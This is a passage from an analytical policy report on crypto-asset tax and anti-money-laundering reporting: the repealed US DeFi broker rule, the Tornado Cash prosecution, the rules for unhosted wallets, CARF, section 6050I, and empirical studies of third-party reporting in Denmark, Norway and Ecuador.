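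Treasury also objected to rewarding businesses for how they design their services. Suppose two businesses offer the same swap at the same fee, but one holds the customer's coins for ten seconds during the swap. Under a custody test, only that business reports. The other has an advantage with customers who would rather not receive tax forms, so the first has a reason to redesign its product. Treasury feared that an exception for services offered through software would push taxpayers to change how they trade. It also refused to limit the rule to providers that charge for each transaction, because they could avoid the rule by changing how they charge.

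An interface prepares the transaction instructions, so it has both assets, the amounts and the wallet address. Where the blockchain is public, the provider could look the transaction up, so some commenters' objection that providers don't monitor whether the customer goes on to sign is weak. The provider would not know what the customer originally paid for the coins, so its forms would have the same gap as those of an exchange that receives coins from outside.

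### Why it might not be

The provider usually doesn't have the customer's name, which a tax authority needs. Treasury pointed to providers' terms and conditions and to the sanctions checks that some of them run. But a website can check a wallet address against a sanctions list without learning whose address it is, so this evidence shows only that providers have some contact with their users. One commenter reported that some providers were already adapting their software to identify customers. The rule required the others to start collecting names and taxpayer numbers and to link them to addresses whose whole history is public. A small software team may not be able to keep those records safe.

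Interfaces are also easy to copy. The trading program accepts a properly signed instruction from anywhere, so a second website can offer the same swap. Copying an interface takes far less than competing with an exchange, where a rival has to attract coins and trading volume and build a business that can hold assets safely. If a company abroad hosts the copy, the IRS may struggle to enforce the reporting duty. If a volunteer hosts it for free, the statute may not apply, because it requires payment. If the user runs the copy on her own computer, nobody is providing her with a service.

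Commenters also argued that publishing software is not brokerage. They compared front-end services to a phone company, an encyclopedia and a torque wrench that someone buys to repair her own car. Treasury replied that the wrench's owner supplies the skill, whereas a front-end provider's instructions determine everything that happens after the customer signs. That reply is fair for a company that runs a website, prepares every order and takes a fee. It is much less convincing for a programmer who posts the code for such a website and never operates one. T.D. 10021 was aimed at the company, but the boundary would have been hard to police because the same people can write the code and run the website.

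On balance, there is a good case for covering large commercial interfaces, but little reason to think that doing so would have caught determined tax evaders. Most retail users can't write their own transaction instructions, as Treasury said, and would probably have stayed with a website they trusted. They are also the users most likely to pay their taxes once they know the IRS has a form reporting their transactions. Someone who moved to DeFi to avoid reporting would have looked for a copy of the website that didn't report.

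### One swap by three routes

Suppose a woman keeps $5,000 of a token in a self-hosted wallet and wants to swap it for another token. She paid $2,000 for it, so she has a taxable gain of $3,000 however she makes the swap. She could use a company's website, or the swap button in her wallet app, or write the instruction herself and send it straight to the trading program, which programmers call a bare contract call. The tests give these answers:

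| Test | Website | Swap button in wallet app | Bare contract call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody (current US rules) | Nobody reports | Nobody reports | Nobody reports |
| Effectuating service (2021 statute, as Treasury read it) | Website company, and possibly others | Wallet company, and possibly others | Possibly the program's operator or the validators |
| Position to know (2023 proposal) | Website company, if it could identify her | Wallet company, if it could identify her | The program's operator, if there is one that could identify her |
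| Front-end service (T.D. 10021) | Website company | Wallet company | Nobody reports |
| Control or sufficient influence (FATF and CARF) | Whoever controls the platform, which may be the website company | Whoever controls the platform, which may be the wallet company | Whoever controls the trading program, if anyone does |

If a user signed a transaction in a wallet app but placed the order on another company's website, T.D. 10021 would have put the reporting duty on that company, because the wallet provided only its basic service.

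T.D. 10021 and the FATF test differ on swaps sent directly to the contract. Under T.D. 10021, reporting depends on the route a user takes, so she can avoid a report by choosing one with no interface. FATF's test depends on who runs the trading program, so a person with an administration key may be responsible for her swap however she sent it. But that person sees only an address. To report her name, he would have to change the program to refuse anyone who had not first identified themselves, and CARF's commentary covers him only if he has enough influence to do that. If nobody can change the program, nobody has to report under a test based on control. The 2021 statute might still cover the validators on its widest reading, but they don't know who she is either, and Treasury chose not to make them brokers.

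### How Congress cancelled the rule

The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent regulation by a joint resolution, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Representative Mike Carey led the resolution against T.D. 10021. According to The Lobby News' *H.J.Res. 25*, the House passed it 292 to 132 on 11 March 2025, and the Senate passed it 70 to 28 on 26 March. The President signed it into law on 10 April (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 119-5*, 2025), and in July the IRS published a notice revoking the rule.

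Jason Smith, chairman of the House tax committee, Ways and Means, told the House that the IRS "was given an inch and took a mile", according to the Congressional Record. He objected to treating decentralised platforms like a centralised bank or a securities broker. In *President Trump Signs Ways & Means Resolution Overturning Biden Administration's Burdensome IRS DeFi Broker Rule* (2025), the committee called the requirements burdensome and unworkable and said they would have crippled the industry. The votes were lopsided enough that many Democrats must have agreed with at least some of these objections.

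PolicySoup's *H.J. Res. 25 (119th) Bill Overview* notes that a disapproval also restricts what the agency can do next. Under the Act, the IRS may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same form", or issue a new one that is substantially the same, unless Congress specifically authorises it in a later law. The Act doesn't define the phrase. It would almost certainly bar a second rule on front-end providers. A rule for people who hold administration keys might be different enough, though an agency that issued one could expect to be sued. The question may arise anyway when the United States implements CARF, whose definition includes some non-custodial platforms.

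Congress left the 2021 definition in place, so the statute still covers anyone who provides a service effectuating transfers. But the duty to file arises only under regulations, and no regulation now applies that definition to non-custodial services.

The revenue at stake is uncertain. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the effects of tax bills for Congress, expected the 2021 changes to raise $28 billion over ten years. Treasury cited this figure to defend its broad reading, arguing that a law confined to agents and dealers would not have raised as much, since the old definition already covered them. This inference is weak because the $28 billion also included new reporting on transfers between brokers and on large crypto payments to businesses, and clearer rules for ordinary exchanges would presumably have raised some revenue by themselves. The estimate has no separate figure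 for DeFi, so it is only an upper limit on what Congress then expected from front-end reporting and is little help in estimating the revenue lost through the repeal.

### Tornado Cash and the liability of developers

A front-end provider that ignored T.D. 10021 would have faced tax penalties, whereas the developers of Tornado Cash have faced sanctions and prison over software that never took custody of users' coins.

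Tornado Cash is a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain. Users deposit coins into a common pool and later withdraw them to a different address, which makes it hard for an observer to link the deposit to the withdrawal. Nobody could change its core programs after launch. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use. Users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the unchangeable programs were not property that Treasury could sanction, because nobody could own or control them. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The court's reasoning in this sanctions case is close to Treasury's own reason for leaving such programs out of T.D. 10021, a tax rule issued a month after the ruling.

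Prosecutors charged Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, on three counts. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that the most serious count alleged he knowingly helped criminals conceal over $1 billion, including hundreds of millions from a theft linked to North Korea. Another alleged that he kept operating the service after Treasury had sanctioned it. In August 2025 a jury failed to agree on either of these counts, but convicted him on the third, conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business.

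That conviction matters most for reporting duties. Money transmitters have these duties, but under FinCEN's guidance, mere suppliers of software do not. If the verdict stands, a developer who keeps working on a service and earns money from it cannot rely on never having held the keys as a defense.

Storm has asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to overturn his conviction for lack of evidence. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* describes an April 2026 hearing at which his lawyers argued that updating and maintaining a lawful service does not make him guilty of what criminals do with it. Prosecutors answered that through this work he had helped money launderers and profited from them. The defence has also cited a unanimous Supreme Court ruling of March 2026 about an internet provider whose customers infringed copyright. According to CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash*, the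 Court held that merely knowing about the infringement did not make the provider liable. To be liable, the provider had to intend the infringement, for example by encouraging it or offering a service tailored to it.

The judge had not yet ruled when CVJ.CH reported that she had set the retrial on the other two counts for 26 April 2027, rather than October 2026 as prosecutors had asked. Each of those two counts carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with up to five years for the count on which the jury convicted him.

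Criminal cases like this complicate the argument over reporting. A firm that has to identify its users and review their trades will learn more about misuse than one that collects nothing, and it may reasonably fear that a prosecutor will use that knowledge against it. But with a clear duty, developers would know what the government expects of them before anyone charges them with a crime.

### Bills for developers who control nothing

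Several members of Congress want to settle the question by statute. They have introduced the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act more than once. Under the bill, "non-controlling" developers and service providers, meaning those who can't move users' assets on their own, would not count as money transmitters merely for writing software or maintaining a network. The bill's test is close to FinCEN's existing one, but unlike guidance, a statute would bind prosecutors and courts.

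The larger bill is the Clarity Act, which would divide the regulation of crypto-assets between the two main US market regulators. It would exempt qualifying DeFi activities from certain requirements, according to Amendment's summary, *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*. The House passed the bill in July 2025 by 294 to 134. Republicans were still changing its DeFi provisions days before the first Senate vote, Crypto in America (2026) reported in *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote*.

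On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*. The main obstacle was the President's crypto business, and developers were a smaller part of the dispute. The Block's *'This one stings': Clarity Act fails procedural Senate vote* (2026) lists the prosecution of software developers among the issues that had delayed the bill for a year. It also reports that Senator Catherine Cortez Masto opposed the bill partly because she thought it would weaken law enforcement's ability to pursue criminals.

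Two days after the vote, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, gave some developers narrower relief. HeadTopics' *SEC and CFTC Step In as US Crypto Lawmaking Stalls* reports that developers whose apps, including self-custodial wallets, only passively help people trade derivatives will not have to register as introducing brokers. Staff can withdraw this relief, and it does not affect tax forms. Protection from money-transmission charges would not, by itself, change who is a broker under the 2021 tax definition either.

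The Clarity Act had made no further progress by 1 December, when Senator-elect Andy Barr called for liability protection for developers and urged regulators to base their own rules on the bill. The bill may not be much easier to pass in the next Senate. MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* notes that the incoming majority includes more crypto sceptics, and that Elizabeth Warren, who spoke against the bill before the September vote, is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee.

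## Transfers between reporting firms and self-hosted wallets

Coins often pass through a regulated firm at least twice, when someone buys them with ordinary money and when someone sells them. In between, they may spend years in self-hosted wallets that no firm reports on. Several regulators therefore leave the wallets alone and make firms collect or report information whenever coins move between them and a wallet. The firm knows its own customer, but it may know only what the customer says about whoever holds the wallet.

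### FinCEN's 2020 proposal

FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020) proposed the most demanding rule for these transfers. It covered banks and money services businesses, a category that includes many crypto exchanges. When a customer moved more than $3,000 to or from a self-hosted wallet, the firm would have had to verify the customer's identity and record the counterparty's name and physical address. Above $10,000, it would also have had to send a report to FinCEN. The same duties would have applied to wallets at financial firms in countries on a FinCEN list, initially Burma, Iran and North Korea.

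To stop people from splitting up large transfers, the proposal would have applied the $10,000 threshold to a customer's total over 24 hours and made it an offence to stay under it deliberately. Sidley's *Banking and Financial Services Update* (2020) noted that firms add up cash transactions by business day instead, and that the proposal would have required them to count transfers at all their offices, including foreign ones.

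FinCEN described the new reports as a crypto version of the ones banks already file on cash transactions above $10,000. But when a customer withdraws $12,000 in cash, the bank reports it without asking whom she plans to pay, whereas an exchange would have had to name the recipient of the coins. Its report would also have included the transaction hash, which identifies the transfer on the blockchain, so FinCEN could have looked up the receiving address and tracked where the coins went next. Coin Center, a crypto advocacy group, was right to complain of a "double standard" here (The Block, *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule*, 2026).

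The evidence for the proposal was mixed. In 2019, FinCEN received reports of about $119 billion in suspicious crypto activity, which it equated to 11.9% of the market. An industry estimate put the illicit share at 1%. But according to a footnote, most of the $119 billion concerned activity before 2019, so the percentage compares several years of suspicious activity with one year of trading. FinCEN's better evidence was at least 17 transactions over $10,000, in 2017 and 2018, between US financial institutions and unhosted wallets linked to the Lazarus Group, which steals crypto for North Korea. The proposal would have required reports of such transactions, although FinCEN evidently found these ones without that requirement.

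FinCEN allowed only 15 days for comments, partly because it feared that delay would encourage people to move their coins out of reporting firms before the rule took effect. It later reopened and extended the comment period, but never issued a final rule. Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* reported a withdrawal in August 2024, but FinCEN (2026) announced the formal withdrawal on 5 October 2026, citing the comments it had received and the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda. Exchanges' existing duties did not change. They must report suspicious transactions, starting at $2,000 for money services businesses, but a $12,000 withdrawal that looks ordinary produces no report to FinCEN.

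A later administration could revive FinCEN's 2020 proposal, though it might have less legal authority to do so. In March 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down FinCEN's reporting rule for certain house sales. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Vacates FinCEN Real Estate Reporting Rule Obligations* (2026), he held that one provision of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering statute, lets FinCEN require internal procedures but not the reports in that rule. The 2020 proposal relied partly on the same provision. However, its reporting requirement for transactions above $10,000 also relied on another provision, covering currency and "monetary instruments", so the ruling would not necessarily block a similar rule.

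### The travel rule and the EU's ownership check

Most countries start from FATF's travel rule, which requires information identifying the sender and recipient to accompany a transfer. Mondaq's *The Travel Rule* traces it to a standard for wire transfers, which FATF extended to crypto firms in 2019. When one exchange sends coins to another, it also passes on the names. No public authority automatically gets a copy, so the rule is strictly a duty to keep and pass on records.

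A self-hosted wallet has no firm behind it to receive the sender's and recipient's names. Under FATF's guidance, the exchange should still collect them from its customer and keep them. FATF lets countries ask for less detail on transfers below 1,000 dollars or euros. ANI's *FATF Warns Criminals Exploit Gaps in Virtual Asset Rules* (2026) reports that 83% of surveyed jurisdictions had passed travel-rule legislation by July 2026, though many were still implementing it.

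The EU's version is the Transfer of Funds Regulation, which has applied in full since 30 December 2024. Crypto firms must collect the information on every transfer, however small. When a customer sends more than €1,000 to a self-hosted address, or receives more than that from one, the firm must also assess whether the customer owns or controls the address. The customer can prove this by signing a message with the wallet's private key or by sending a small amount the firm specifies. If the address belongs to somebody else, the firm must take precautions in proportion to the risk, which may include verifying that person's identity. The regulation does not apply to transfers between two people that involve no crypto firm.

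This check is stronger than FinCEN's in one respect. FinCEN would have required the exchange to collect the counterparty's name but to verify only its own customer, so a money launderer could have made up a recipient. The EU firm gets a signature that is hard to fake, but it proves only that the customer could use the key on the day of the test. She may have borrowed the key, and she can later give a copy to someone else.

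FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (March 2026) keeps to the principle that anti-money-laundering duties generally fall on intermediaries rather than individuals, with exceptions such as sanctions. It also lists measures that governments and firms have tried for transfers between firms and unhosted wallets. Some firms cap the amount a customer can send to an unhosted wallet, or use blockchain analysis to judge how risky the wallet is. Some countries refuse to license platforms that allow such transfers. Singapore expects precautions such as allowing transfers only to the customer's own wallet.

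Under a restriction like Singapore's, the exchange knows whose wallet it is sending coins to. But a customer who wants to pay a shop in crypto has to send the coins to her own wallet first and pay from there, so the exchange has no record of the payment to the shop, which an investigator would probably want to see.

### CARF's yearly total

The OECD's CARF, a tax scheme, requires much less information about each transfer. For each type of crypto-asset, the exchange reports one yearly entry with the total value and number of units that the customer sent to addresses it does not know to belong to another crypto firm or a financial institution. The entry does not include those addresses or the recipients' names.

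A customer can't reduce this figure by making many small withdrawals, since they all count towards the same total. But the total can be too high, because coins she sends to a foreign exchange are counted as if they went to a self-hosted wallet when her own exchange doesn't recognise the address.

The entry mainly gives a tax authority a reason to ask questions. Someone who moved $2 million off an exchange and never declared a crypto sale afterwards may just be holding the coins, but an auditor would want to ask. That seems proportionate to a tax authority's needs, but the entry would be of little use to police trying to follow a ransom payment.

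### One withdrawal of $12,000

Suppose a woman withdraws $12,000 in bitcoin from an exchange to her self-hosted wallet in March. In May she uses $11,000 of it to pay a furniture maker, wallet to wallet.

| Design | Trigger | Information on the withdrawal | Who receives it | Where the view ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN's 2020 proposal (withdrawn) | Over $3,000 for records, over $10,000 for a report | Her name and address, the amount, the transaction hash, and the wallet owner's name, which is also hers | FinCEN | At the furniture maker's address, which has no name attached |
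| FATF travel rule | Any transfer, with fuller details from $1,000 | Her name and account, the wallet address, and the owner's name as she gives it | The exchange, which must produce it on request | At the exchange's own files, until an authority asks |
| EU Transfer of Funds Regulation | Any transfer, with an ownership check above €1,000 | The same, plus evidence that she controls the wallet | The exchange, which must produce it on request | At the exchange's own files, until an authority asks |
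| CARF | Any transfer, added up over the year | Her name, her taxpayer number and the yearly total | The tax authority where she lives | At the total |

None of the four would have required anyone to report the payment in May. Under FinCEN's proposal, the agency could have seen $11,000 leave the customer's wallet on the public ledger, but not who received it. If the furniture maker then deposited the coins at his own exchange, that exchange would have reported him too, and the two reports together would have shown who paid whom. An EU investigator who was already suspicious could find this out by asking both exchanges. CARF would produce one total for the customer and another for the furniture maker, with nothing to connect them.

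All this assumes that coins return to a regulated firm within a few steps, but professional launderers add many more. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.46 billion in crypto and moved it through more than 125,000 wallets on the Ethereum blockchain, according to FATF. Some criminals may not need to return their coins to a regulated firm. FATF has found cases in which they bought prohibited goods with stablecoins and never cashed out through an intermediary, but it has little data on how common this is, or on how much value moves directly between self-hosted wallets. If ordinary shops and suppliers begin to accept crypto and spend it again, the authorities will learn less from every design in the table than they do now.

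Unlike bitcoin, many stablecoins have an issuer who can act on a self-hosted wallet. The issuer can see each transfer of its coins on a public blockchain and can often program them so that a particular address can't move them. If the woman had withdrawn one of these stablecoins instead of bitcoin, she alone would have held the keys, but a company could still have frozen her balance. FATF suggests that countries consider requiring issuers to monitor, and possibly report on, how people use their coins after the first sale. An issuer normally identifies only its direct customers, so most of what it could report would be addresses without names. FATF also warns that sanctioned Iranian groups may switch to DAI, a stablecoin with no freeze function, in response to the freezing of coins linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard in mid-2025.

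### A duty on the person who gets paid

US law also has a reporting duty that could apply to the furniture maker himself. Under section 6050I of the tax code, anyone who receives more than $10,000 in cash in the course of a trade or business, in one transaction or several related ones, must file a form with the payer's name, address and taxpayer number within 15 days. The 2021 infrastructure act made digital assets count as cash for this purpose. The duty applies even when no intermediary is involved.

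The furniture maker could probably comply, because he has a contract with his customer and can refuse to deliver the table until she gives him her details. Asking for her taxpayer number would be awkward, but car dealers who accept cash already have to ask for it.

Other recipients may have no way to find out who paid them. On most blockchains, nobody can decline an incoming transfer, so a business that publishes its address may receive $15,000 from a stranger. A professional trader who swaps coins on a decentralised exchange receives coins from a pool that thousands of people may have paid into, and it is unclear which of them, if any, is the payer. A validator that adds a block to the blockchain earns new coins issued under the network's rules, so there is no payer. The form is designed for payments from someone who can be asked to identify themselves.

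Enforcement would be hard because the IRS would depend on the decentralised kind of reporting that Lederman ranked last. It would receive reports from the most compliant businesses but not from a dealer in stolen goods. Deliberately failing to file is a crime, which is more of a worry for honest recipients who can't identify their payers than for the dealer, who is already breaking the law.

The change was due to apply from the start of 2024. That January, the IRS announced that businesses did not have to count digital assets toward the $10,000 reporting threshold until it issued regulations. Those regulations would need to define who the payer is when a payment comes from a program.

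### A name attached to an address

All these designs, except CARF's totals, face the privacy objection that commenters raised against putting addresses on tax forms. A bank statement covers one period, whereas an address linked to a name reveals past and future payments. If FinCEN had received the report on the $12,000 withdrawal, it could have watched the woman's wallet for years without asking anyone for another record. It could also have identified her payments to a clinic or a political group if it knew their addresses.

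National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* observes that the 2020 proposal would have made firms collect identifying information about people with whom they had no relationship. These people, on the other side of a transfer, also have reason to object, because they never agreed to the exchange's terms and may not know that it has a file on them. Their information could also leak, as exchanges' customer data has before.

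Supporters of reporting can reasonably reply that the ledger was public before regulators took an interest in it, and that the woman chose to use it. The exchange already knows her name and the address she withdrew to. FinCEN also argued that the ledger alone is often not enough for investigators, because they may have no names to match to the addresses and because some coins and techniques obscure the trail. On this view, the report makes the public record useful by linking a name to an address.

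A wallet's owner can also limit what a report reveals. Many wallets can generate a new address for each payment, so attaching a name to one address does not immediately expose the others. The owner may link them again, however, by spending coins from several addresses together. Reporting rules can also cover precautions like this. In 2023 FinCEN proposed making financial firms report transactions that involved "mixing" and had a foreign connection, and its broad definition of mixing included single-use wallets. It withdrew that proposal on the same day as the one on unhosted wallets. The Block reports that FinCEN acknowledged a possible "chilling effect on legitimate activity" and cited a White House working group's finding that lawful users may want mixers for financial privacy. FinCEN still believes that criminals use mixers to hinder investigations.

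Both sides recognize that a name linked to a wallet address reveals far more than a name alone, so their dispute is mostly about what a routine report should contain. From a yearly total like CARF's, the tax authority can see that there is something to ask about, but the exchange keeps the addresses until the authority asks for them. FinCEN's proposal would have required firms to report the name and transaction hash together for every transfer above $10,000, including those that nobody had reason to suspect. The CARF approach slows investigations somewhat, but it exposes far fewer people who have done nothing wrong.

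### Bank records, exchange records and the Constitution

US courts have mostly upheld financial reporting requirements for intermediaries. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge that banks, some of their customers and a civil liberties group had brought against the Bank Secrecy Act. The Court reasoned that banks were parties to the transactions they had to record and report, and had no unlimited right to conduct their affairs in secret. It did not decide whether reports on domestic transactions above $10,000 violated customers' rights, because none of the customers in the case had said they made such transactions.

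Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, voted with the majority but warned that significantly extending the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a good deal about a person's activities and beliefs. The $10,000 threshold was also worth more then, over $60,000 in today's money.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records because they have already shared the information with someone else. Courts have since applied this third-party doctrine to crypto exchanges. The IRS used a court-approved summons to obtain records on more than 14,000 customers of the exchange Coinbase, and one of them, James Harper, sued. He argued that his records were more revealing than a bank's because they could lead the IRS to his other transactions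 on the blockchain. The federal appeals court in Boston ruled against him in September 2024, treating the exchange's records much like a bank's, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

Harper relied mainly on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term records of a mobile phone's location, even though the phone company held them. The cases are somewhat similar because a wallet address linked to a name can also reveal years of someone's life. But carrying a phone everywhere is almost a necessity, whereas Harper chose to open an account with an exchange and could have kept his coins elsewhere.

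Section 6050I is harder for the government to defend. In *Carman v. Yellen*, Coin Center and several crypto users argued that Congress had no power to make people report on each other in this way, that the reports were unreasonable searches, and that the reports would expose supporters of groups that accept crypto donations. A trial court dismissed the case as premature. In August 2024 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati revived those three claims, but not the Fifth Amendment claims, such as self-incrimination. It decided that the plaintiffs could sue now, but did not rule on whether the law was constitutional.

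The reasoning in *Miller* applies less well to a payment between two users than to an exchange account. Harper gave Coinbase his details to get a service from it. The furniture maker's customer would give him her taxpayer number only because the statute required him to ask for it, and a court might not consider it voluntarily shared. The government can answer that businesses have long had to file the same form for cash, and that a buyer who objects to the form can pay by card.

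## What broker reporting has achieved and what it has cost

Courts have mostly let governments demand reports from banks and exchanges. Economists have good evidence on how much extra tax reporting produces for wages and bank interest, some evidence for offshore bank accounts, and very little for crypto-assets.

### The Danish audit experiment

In Denmark, employers, banks and other third parties report about 95% of all personal income to the tax agency. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on 42,784 Danish taxpayers. The agency thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

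The auditors found an evasion rate of 0.3% on income that a third party had reported, against 37% on income that only the taxpayer reported, according to the study's working paper. The economists concluded that evasion is low in rich countries mainly because third-party reports make cheating difficult, and much less because people are reluctant to cheat, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

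The agency randomised the audits and letters but not third-party reporting, so the experiment supports causal claims only about the first two. Much self-reported income comes from self-employment, which is easy to hide for other reasons too, such as customers paying in cash. A new reporting duty on some type of income would therefore not necessarily cut its evasion rate from 37% to 0.3%. But it is hard to attribute such a large gap to differences in honesty, since people with a side business usually also have a bank account and often a wage.

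US figures show a similar pattern. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives IRS estimates of misreporting for tax years 2014 to 2016 in GAO's *Tax Gap*:

| Third-party reporting | Example | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial, with tax withheld | Wages | 1% |
| Substantial, nothing withheld | Bank interest | 6% |
| Some | Capital gains | 15% |
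| Little or none | Sole proprietors' profits | 55% |

Income with little or no reporting also accounts for much of the underreported tax. The IRS projected that individuals would underreport $381 billion of income tax for 2022, including $179 billion on this kind of income, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*.

These comparisons are also descriptive. They suggest a more modest target for crypto brokers than the 1% for wages, because brokers do not routinely withhold tax from crypto sales. Bank interest is a better comparison, and ordinary capital gains may be closer still as long as most forms omit the cost basis. The estimates provide little information about crypto itself, because the IRS lacks the data to measure evasion there properly.

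### When the report shows only the proceeds

Ecuador's tax authority compared firms' declared revenue with information from third parties, and notified firms that had declared less than that information showed. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that most of the notified firms did not respond. Those that did raised their declared revenue, and matched the third-party figure when the authority had told them what it was. They also raised their declared costs, by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue, according to the working paper.

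If a firm left out $100,000 of revenue and then corrects its return in this way, its declared costs rise by $96,000 and its taxable profit rises by only $4,000. At a tax rate of 25%, the tax authority collects $1,000 instead of the $25,000 it might have expected.

Because the notices were a natural experiment, this is reasonably good causal evidence about firms that amended their returns. It doesn't show that all the newly reported costs were false, since a firm that hides a sale may also leave out what it spent on the goods to avoid drawing attention to the sale.

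In the United States, firms that process card payments have reported small businesses' card receipts to the IRS since 2011. *Does Credit-Card Information Reporting Improve Small-Business Tax Compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) found that the businesses most affected declared more receipts, but also declared higher expenses, which offset much of the increase.

Most of the first Forms 1099-DA leave out the basis, which is what the seller paid for the coins. Sellers can therefore overstate it to reduce their taxable gain, much as firms in Ecuador raised their reported costs when the tax authority confronted them with third-party reports of their revenue. The IRS can ask for purchase records in an audit, but it audits few people, so the basis reporting that begins with coins bought in 2026 is likely to matter more than its late start suggests. Sellers will still be able to overstate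 the basis of coins they transferred to the broker from elsewhere.

### Norwegian investors who did not declare

Since 2019, Norway's tax administration has openly used subpoenas to obtain complete trading records, with names, from the country's crypto exchanges. Every tax season, the tax administration announces how many crypto investors it has identified, and the major exchanges email their customers about the tax rules and offer free tools for preparing a return.

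*Crypto Tax Evasion* (Meling, Mogstad and Vestre, 2024) linked the exchanges' records to tax returns for 2021. Of the 80,888 people with holdings from a domestic exchange, 16,507 declared any crypto and 80% declared none. The researchers also estimated how many people held crypto only on foreign exchanges or directly on a blockchain. They took the share of Norwegians who said in a national survey that they owned crypto and subtracted those who appeared in the exchange data. About 91% of this group failed to declare.

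The 11-point difference between the two groups may overstate the effect of data sharing, because people who intend to pay their taxes may prefer a regulated Norwegian exchange. Even if data sharing caused the whole difference, it changed the behaviour of only about one investor in nine.

Much of this noncompliance involves little money. Norwegians must declare their holdings even if they owe nothing, and many owe nothing because they have not sold at a gain and are not rich enough to pay wealth tax. Meling and colleagues put the average tax evaded by a noncomplier between $200 and $1,087. The lower figure counts only tax on domestic-exchange activity, while the upper one is based on what people who do declare owe. The penalty is 20% of the tax, so someone caught evading $200 would pay a $40 penalty.

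The low amounts also limit what the authority can usefully spend on enforcement. In November 2020 it sent reminders to 1,401 people who had declared crypto for 2018 but not for 2019. Meling and colleagues estimate that the letters raised the probability of compliance by 25 percentage points and brought in just about enough tax to cover their cost. The authority wrote to everyone in this position, so there was no randomly chosen control group. Audits cost more, and the researchers calculate that auditing people drawn from the general population would cover its cost only within a very narrow range of ages and incomes.

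The number of Norwegians declaring crypto rose from 6,470 in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *Norway sees surge in cryptocurrency tax declarations*, to 36,549 in 2021, according to Meling and colleagues. Officials credit enforcement, education campaigns and better digital systems for the growth up to 2024, though more people also owned crypto by then. A 2026 revision of the Norwegian study still finds high noncompliance in every year from 2018 to 2024, according to Boas and Barake (2024) in *Enforcing Taxes on Cryptocurrencies*.

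### Denmark's crypto subpoenas

A study by Boas and Barake, updated in August 2026, is the closest thing to a test of broker reporting for crypto. On 14 January 2019, the Danish tax agency ordered all domestic exchanges to hand over records of their customers' transactions from 2016 to 2018. The order surprised customers. People who traded only on foreign exchanges were not affected, so the economists used them as a comparison group.

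The study followed 9,903 investors who had used a Danish exchange before the order and 8,088 who had used only foreign ones. Its difference-in-differences method compares how much each group changed, and it supports a causal claim if the two groups would have changed in the same proportion without the order. That assumption is plausible because the groups had similar incomes and their declared gains moved together before the order. But few people in either group declared anything before the 2017 boom, so the earlier years are a fairly weak check on it.

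By 2020, the order had raised the gains declared by the Danish-exchange group by 104% of their 2017 level. They had declared 10.2 million kroner in 2017, about $1.4 million, so the increase was worth 10.6 million kroner. Doubling a small number still leaves a small number, so Boas and Barake also estimated how much these investors really gained in 2020:

1. Declared gains in the foreign-exchange group fell by 56.1% between 2017 and 2020. The same fall would have taken the Danish-exchange group from 10.2 million kroner to 4.48 million.
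2. In 2017, investors had declared 11.2% of their gains. If that rate had not changed, 4.48 million kroner of declared gains would imply 40 million of real ones.
3. The increase of 10.6 million kroner is therefore 26.5% of the real gains.

On these figures, the order raised the declared share from about 11% to about 38%. The second step is the weakest. If investors would have declared 20% of their gains in 2020 anyway, the real total would be only 22.4 million kroner, and the effect would be 47% of that total. The 104% increase does not depend on this assumption, so the order clearly had an effect, but its size relative to what people owed is uncertain.

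Most of the improvement came from large traders. In every year from 2017 to 2021, over 90% of people who sold crypto on a Danish exchange declared neither a gain nor a loss. Among the top tenth of sellers, the noncompliant share of sales fell to 55% by 2021, while for everyone else it stayed around 90%. Large traders presumably expected the tax agency to look at them first.

That isn't necessarily good news for revenue, because large traders owe only part of the tax. Boas and Barake attribute 55% of the missing tax to the top tenth. They estimate the total for 2021 at 419 million kroner, or 1.4% of Denmark's tax revenue from financial assets. They multiplied figures for 2,401 investors by 162.5 to get this estimate, and they advise considerable caution. Investors who stayed on Danish exchanges after the order may well be more honest than those who left.

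### Offshore deposits

Before crypto, economists studied displacement in bank accounts. In 2009, under pressure from the G20 countries, tax havens began signing treaties that let another government ask for information about its residents' accounts. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) compared deposits in havens from countries that had signed a treaty with the haven to deposits from countries that had not. A treaty reduced deposits from the home country by roughly 11%, but depositors mostly moved the money to havens that had no treaty with their government instead of bringing it home.

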